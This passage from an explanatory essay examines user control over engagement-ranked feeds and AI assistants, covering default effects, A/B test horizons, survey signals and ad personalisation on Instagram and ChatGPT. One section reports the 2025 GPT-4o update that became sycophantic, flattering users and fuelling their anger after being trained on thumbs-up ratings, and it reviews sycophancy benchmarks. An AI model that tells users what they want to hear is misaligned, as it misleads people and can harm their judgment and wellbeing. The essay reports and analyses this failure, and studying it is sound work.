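In the first two cases, the default hardly matters and the Commission's approach is enough. In the last, 77 people in 100 keep whichever feed they get by default, and EDRi would be right that a switch leaves most of them with the company's choice. But this wouldn't show that they want the non-profiled feed, because they would keep that too if it were the default. To learn which feed they want, Meta, or a regulator that could make it run the trial, would need to ask people in both groups after a few weeks whether they were getting what they wanted and whether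 their time was well spent.

The trial would also have to use a fair version of each feed. Bits of Freedom complained that the non-profiled feed lacked essential functions, and neither court ordered Meta to put them back. If people left that feed because it lacked those functions, Meta would be wrong to conclude that they preferred to be profiled.

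## What user control costs an engagement-based business

A company that gives a random group of users a feed without profiling is likely to lose viewing time, and with it advertising revenue. Smaller requests can have the same effect. If Dana bans road rage from her feed and goes to bed earlier, Instagram shows her fewer ads. But some companies have made changes that reduced use at first and increased it later. OpenAI also withdrew a version of ChatGPT that people had liked in tests. So the apparent cost of user control depends on what a company measures and for how long.

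### How an edit loses an experiment

Suppose Dana watches for 30 minutes a day and sees an ad every three minutes, for which advertisers pay half a cent each. The company earns 5 cents a day from her. If her ban works and she watches for 24 minutes, it earns 4 cents, or about $3.65 less over a year. (In practice, advertisers may pay more to reach someone likely to buy, so revenue doesn't follow minutes exactly.)

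A platform can end up giving Dana's edit little weight without anyone deciding to. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes how platforms set goals. The whole company aims for revenue or daily users. Teams have goals for 6 to 12 months, which they check against a holdback, a random group of users who don't get the team's changes. But they usually decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks. A change that increases viewing during the test is easy to justify. If an engineer makes the feed follow edits more closely and people watch 3% less, someone has to argue for launching what looks like a failure.

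A longer test could lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose 100,000 people get a feed that reflects their edits, and another 100,000 keep the old one. People with the new feed watch 29.1 minutes a day instead of 30, but 2% of them quit each month instead of 3%. The table shows each group's total daily watch time.

| Time since the change | Old feed, million minutes | New feed, million minutes | Difference |
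|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 2.95 | 2.88 | −2.5% |
| Three months | 2.74 | 2.74 | 0% |
| Six months | 2.50 | 2.58 | +3.2% |
| One year | 2.08 | 2.28 | +9.7% |

The company would reject the new feed after two weeks, but after six months it would prefer the feed and have regained nearly all the viewing it lost at the start. The early test misses the benefit because few people have had time to quit, and the company can't yet distinguish people who have quit for good from those on holiday.

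This example assumes that fewer people quit when the feed obeys their edits. If 3% quit each month in both groups, the new feed would remain 3% behind, and a longer test would show the same loss. The company would also still be measuring minutes. If Dana wants to use the app less without quitting, a feed that helps her do so will look worse than one that doesn't, however long the test runs.

### Losses that reversed and losses that lasted

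Cunningham and colleagues based their review on a workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. They separate public evidence from what participants reported privately, which outsiders can't check. The table shows the main public results on use over time.

| Change | Effect on use | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube began ranking by watch time as well as clicks (2012) | Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long term | YouTube |
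| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but had recovered and risen above the comparison group's after three months | A YouTube executive, in a 2017 book |
| Facebook removed some quality ratings from the ranking for a random group | Impressions were up about 0.4% after one month, but activity was lower after two years | Leaked documents and a 2023 book |
| Facebook tried a partly chronological feed (2018) | Time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended | Leaked documents |
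| Facebook and Instagram tried partly chronological feeds (2020) | Time spent fell by an average of 20% and 10% over three months | A 2023 academic paper |
| Twitter kept a group on a chronological feed from 2016 | The group saw about 38% fewer posts a day | A 2022 paper |

In the first three cases, the early result was misleading. YouTube would have drawn the wrong conclusion about trashy videos even after three weeks, which is longer than most launch tests. But YouTube reported its own results, and companies are probably more willing to talk about sacrifices that ended up helping them. This is less of a concern with Facebook's results because the company didn't choose to publish the first of them.

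None of these three changes followed users' instructions. YouTube decided which videos were trashy and demoted them for everyone, including people who enjoyed them. The results are evidence that people can tire of a feed full of things they click on, but not that they would stay longer with a feed that follows their instructions.

The losses from chronological feeds lasted, and several platforms at the workshop also reported lower retention over months or years among users given these feeds. However, the companies assigned people to the feeds, and someone who has chosen a chronological feed may be happier with it. The comparison was also with each platform's full ranking system, which does more than predict engagement. In the 2020 experiments, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram under chronological ranking. A platform could avoid some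 of this by keeping quality ratings in its non-profiled feed, since the ratings don't depend on who is viewing it.

### What surveys and controls have done

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts in their rankings. A platform asks a small random sample of users something like "Is this post worth your time?" and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. At that level, the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation in answers, so a prediction of Dana's answer would be a poor substitute for asking her.

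Several participants said that at least one of their survey models was linked to long-term retention, though other models weren't. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence of such a link. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12%, but the result doesn't show that people got more of what they wanted or came back more often.

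A company can also influence a survey's results through its wording. Multiple platforms have experimented with questions until the answers matched quality ratings they already used. A company can then present its own judgement as what its users want, even if different wording would have produced different answers.

Measuring whether a change makes people more satisfied overall is harder still. Broad attitudes usually move by less than 0.05 standard deviations when a ranking changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, a company needs about 6,300 survey answers in each group. For an effect of 0.01, it needs about 157,000. The company can record clicks from every user at no extra cost. Even a team willing to give up some viewing for satisfaction may have no reliable way to show that satisfaction rose.

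Usually, a few percent of people at most use ranking controls, though on one platform, making them more prominent raised use as much as tenfold. Low use also limits how much viewing a company loses by offering a control, so it can offer one that it would never turn on for everyone. According to a Meta document quoted in a court case, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the feature on, whereas 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Suppose a control over the feed had the same uptake and reduced its users' viewing by 10%. Offering it would reduce total viewing by about 0.07%, while making it the default would reduce total viewing by 3.5%.

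The few people who object to posts can still improve the feed for others. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When it used light negative feedback, such as tapping the X on a post, to predict what people would dislike, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%. Some people also use controls to keep others from seeing certain posts, so platforms limit how much these signals count.

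There was no strong evidence that showing people how the system works raises or lowers retention. One platform had success with explanations such as "person X also clicked this", but it attributed this to their social appeal, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if Dana could read her profile.

### The ChatGPT update that people liked

Training an assistant on thumbs-ups may not avoid the problem of a feed trained on clicks, even though a thumbs-up is a stated preference. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

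OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training uses several reward signals to rate a model's answers and makes highly rated answers more likely. In one update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose Dana asks for help with her letter about the van driver she chased. An honest reply tells her the chase was dangerous, and scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval. A flattering reply praises her for standing up for herself, and scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on approval. If approval has 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply does, 0.72 to 0.68. Dana's thumbs-up may also affect other people, because OpenAI trains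 one model for all of them.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model's responses were a problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Besides flattering people, the model fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

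In OpenAI's usual A/B tests, users seemed to like the new model, based on their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reactions and launched it, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI presented such ratings as an ordinary part of training and blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks that using thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI still considers the thumbs signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means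 something went wrong.

Dana gives her rating seconds after reading the reply, before she has sent the letter or thought about the chase. Waiting longer might not fix this. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a study in *Science* with 2,405 participants. After one conversation with a flattering AI, people were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make peace. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Yet people trusted the flattering AI more and were more eager to use it again.

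If that enthusiasm lasts, a year-long retention test would favour the flattering assistant too. Asking people later whether they endorse its advice may not help either, because the flattery could have convinced them. A week later, Dana might still believe she was right to chase the van. The study measured people's intentions after a conversation, so it can't show how long the effect lasts.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and to long-term satisfaction, and offer users more control, including a choice of personalities. That choice would help people who want blunt advice, but it would also let people who enjoy flattery choose more of it.

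### How researchers measure sycophancy in 2026

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which examines where in training sycophancy arises, uses three tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | What counts as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Defend a correct answer when the user disputes it | Changing to a wrong answer |
| Perez | Respond to a user who has given an opinion on politics, philosophy or language technology | Agreeing with the opinion |
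| ELEPHANT | Respond to someone whose self-image is at stake | Protecting that self-image too much |

ELEPHANT includes posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. *SyPS* (2026) selects posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault, and counts a reply as sycophantic if it clears the poster. According to Lee, the AI models in the *Science* study sided with the poster in 51% of about 2,000 such cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes another test, SYCON Bench, which measures how quickly and how often a model gives way under repeated pressure.

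SycEval gives the clearest results because its questions have correct answers. In the other tests, a model may agree with a user's politics by coincidence, and a majority on Reddit can be wrong. The tests compare the reply with a fact, an opinion or other people's verdict, so a model could pass all of them and still give Dana advice she wouldn't endorse.

A Stanford study of how language models' known weaknesses change over time found that sycophancy was one of three that got worse, according to Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Almost half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them.

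### Whether edits reach the ads

On Instagram, people edit their feed and their ads in different places. Meta lists Your Algorithm among its content controls and says the list doesn't cover ad controls. CTI Digital's *Instagram’s algorithm isn’t hiding anymore* states that Your Algorithm doesn't apply to ads. Instagram directs people to a separate Ad preferences page to control ads. *How to limit Instagram from using your data for AI and ads* (Božović, 2026) explains that people can also stop Instagram from using their activity outside the app to choose ads.

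So if Dana removes "dieting" from her topics, she may still get ads for diet pills until she changes her ad settings too. Her edits could also affect ads indirectly, because CTI Digital, a marketing agency, expects people's edits to help Meta understand what they want and target ads better, though Meta hasn't announced this. Dana might not mind ads for chisels after adding "woodworking", but she added the topic to get better videos.

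ChatGPT's ads are more closely connected to what the assistant remembers. OpenAI began testing them in the United States in February 2026, and its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported in October that they were available in 89 countries. They appear only on the Free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says the system considers the current chat and basic context such as general location. If someone has personalised ads on, it can also use their past chats, memories and reactions to earlier ads.

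| What Dana does | What happens to her ads |
|---|---|
| Deletes a saved memory but keeps the chat it came from | The chat can still influence them |
| Turns off "Past chats and memory" in the ad settings | Past chats and memories no longer influence them |
| Turns off "Personalize ads" | They depend on the current chat and basic context |
| Deletes her ads data | OpenAI stops using her ad history and ad topics, but her chats remain |

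An edit to ChatGPT's memory can therefore affect ads, but it is a less reliable way to control them than the ad switches. The ads policy doesn't specify whether OpenAI's "Don't mention this again" option, which leaves the source in place, applies to ads. The connection doesn't work in reverse, so if Dana hides an ad for diet pills, ChatGPT doesn't add that to its memory.

It is less clear whether ads are personalised by default. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that the American test matched ads to past chats. In August, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that OpenAI would ask people to opt in before personalising their ads. The help page focuses on how to turn personalisation off, and says that personalised ads aren't initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

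OpenAI says advertisers can't see people's chats or memories, and that ads don't appear near sensitive topics such as health. Its help page doesn't say whether a memory about Dana's eating disorder could influence an ad in a later chat about running shoes.

OpenAI also says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it doesn't optimise for time spent, but longer use still gives it more places to show ads. People on the Free plan can remove ads without paying, but they get fewer messages and may lose features such as image generation. Dana can therefore refuse all ads only by accepting these limits or paying.

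### Whether control pays for itself

The opposing view is that user control is good for business because it gives companies better data and makes users more trusting and more likely to stay. EMARKETER's *Instagram's Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers* suggests that the Your Algorithm feature could increase engagement if people find their feeds more relevant, and could teach marketers what people want to see. It also warns that users may see the feature as a way to collect more data, and that brands may disappear from feeds that people narrow to niche interests. EMARKETER itself forecasts that average daily time on Instagram will stay at 17 minutes in 2026 and 2027 and rise to 18 minutes in 2028.

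The argument that users' edits give a company useful data has the best support. Facebook's experience with negative feedback shows that a few objections can improve predictions for many people, and when someone adds an interest, the company can learn that they like something they have never watched. But a company can get this benefit by treating edits as evidence, without applying them as the user intended.

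There is less evidence on trust. In the news experiment, matching articles to people's ideal preferences reduced clicks by 12 percentage points but made people more likely to believe the company had their interests at heart. In Facebook's internal research, however, even significant product changes generally had no detectable effect on whether users thought the company cared about them. OpenAI reported that ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust, but it didn't publish the measures, and the finding is about ads rather than user control.

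The most relevant evidence on retention is Meta's decision to keep the system behind Your Algorithm. Guo and colleagues report that parts of it have run for more than a year and that it now covers Facebook as well as Instagram. People watch videos on their added interests for 10% less time, which Meta evidently finds acceptable. It might have kept the system for its effect on retention, or to satisfy regulators and the press. Meta could find out whether following people's edits makes them stay by running its five-group experiment for a year.

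Even if giving users control is profitable on average, a company would have a reason to follow only the profitable edits. Dana's request for woodworking might keep her on Instagram for years. But granting her wish to stop at half past eleven would reduce her viewing time every night, so it is profitable only if she would otherwise have left. In the two-system model, she leaves once the app makes her worse off overall. Until then, she can lose a lot of sleep, and the company has no commercial reason to help her stop.
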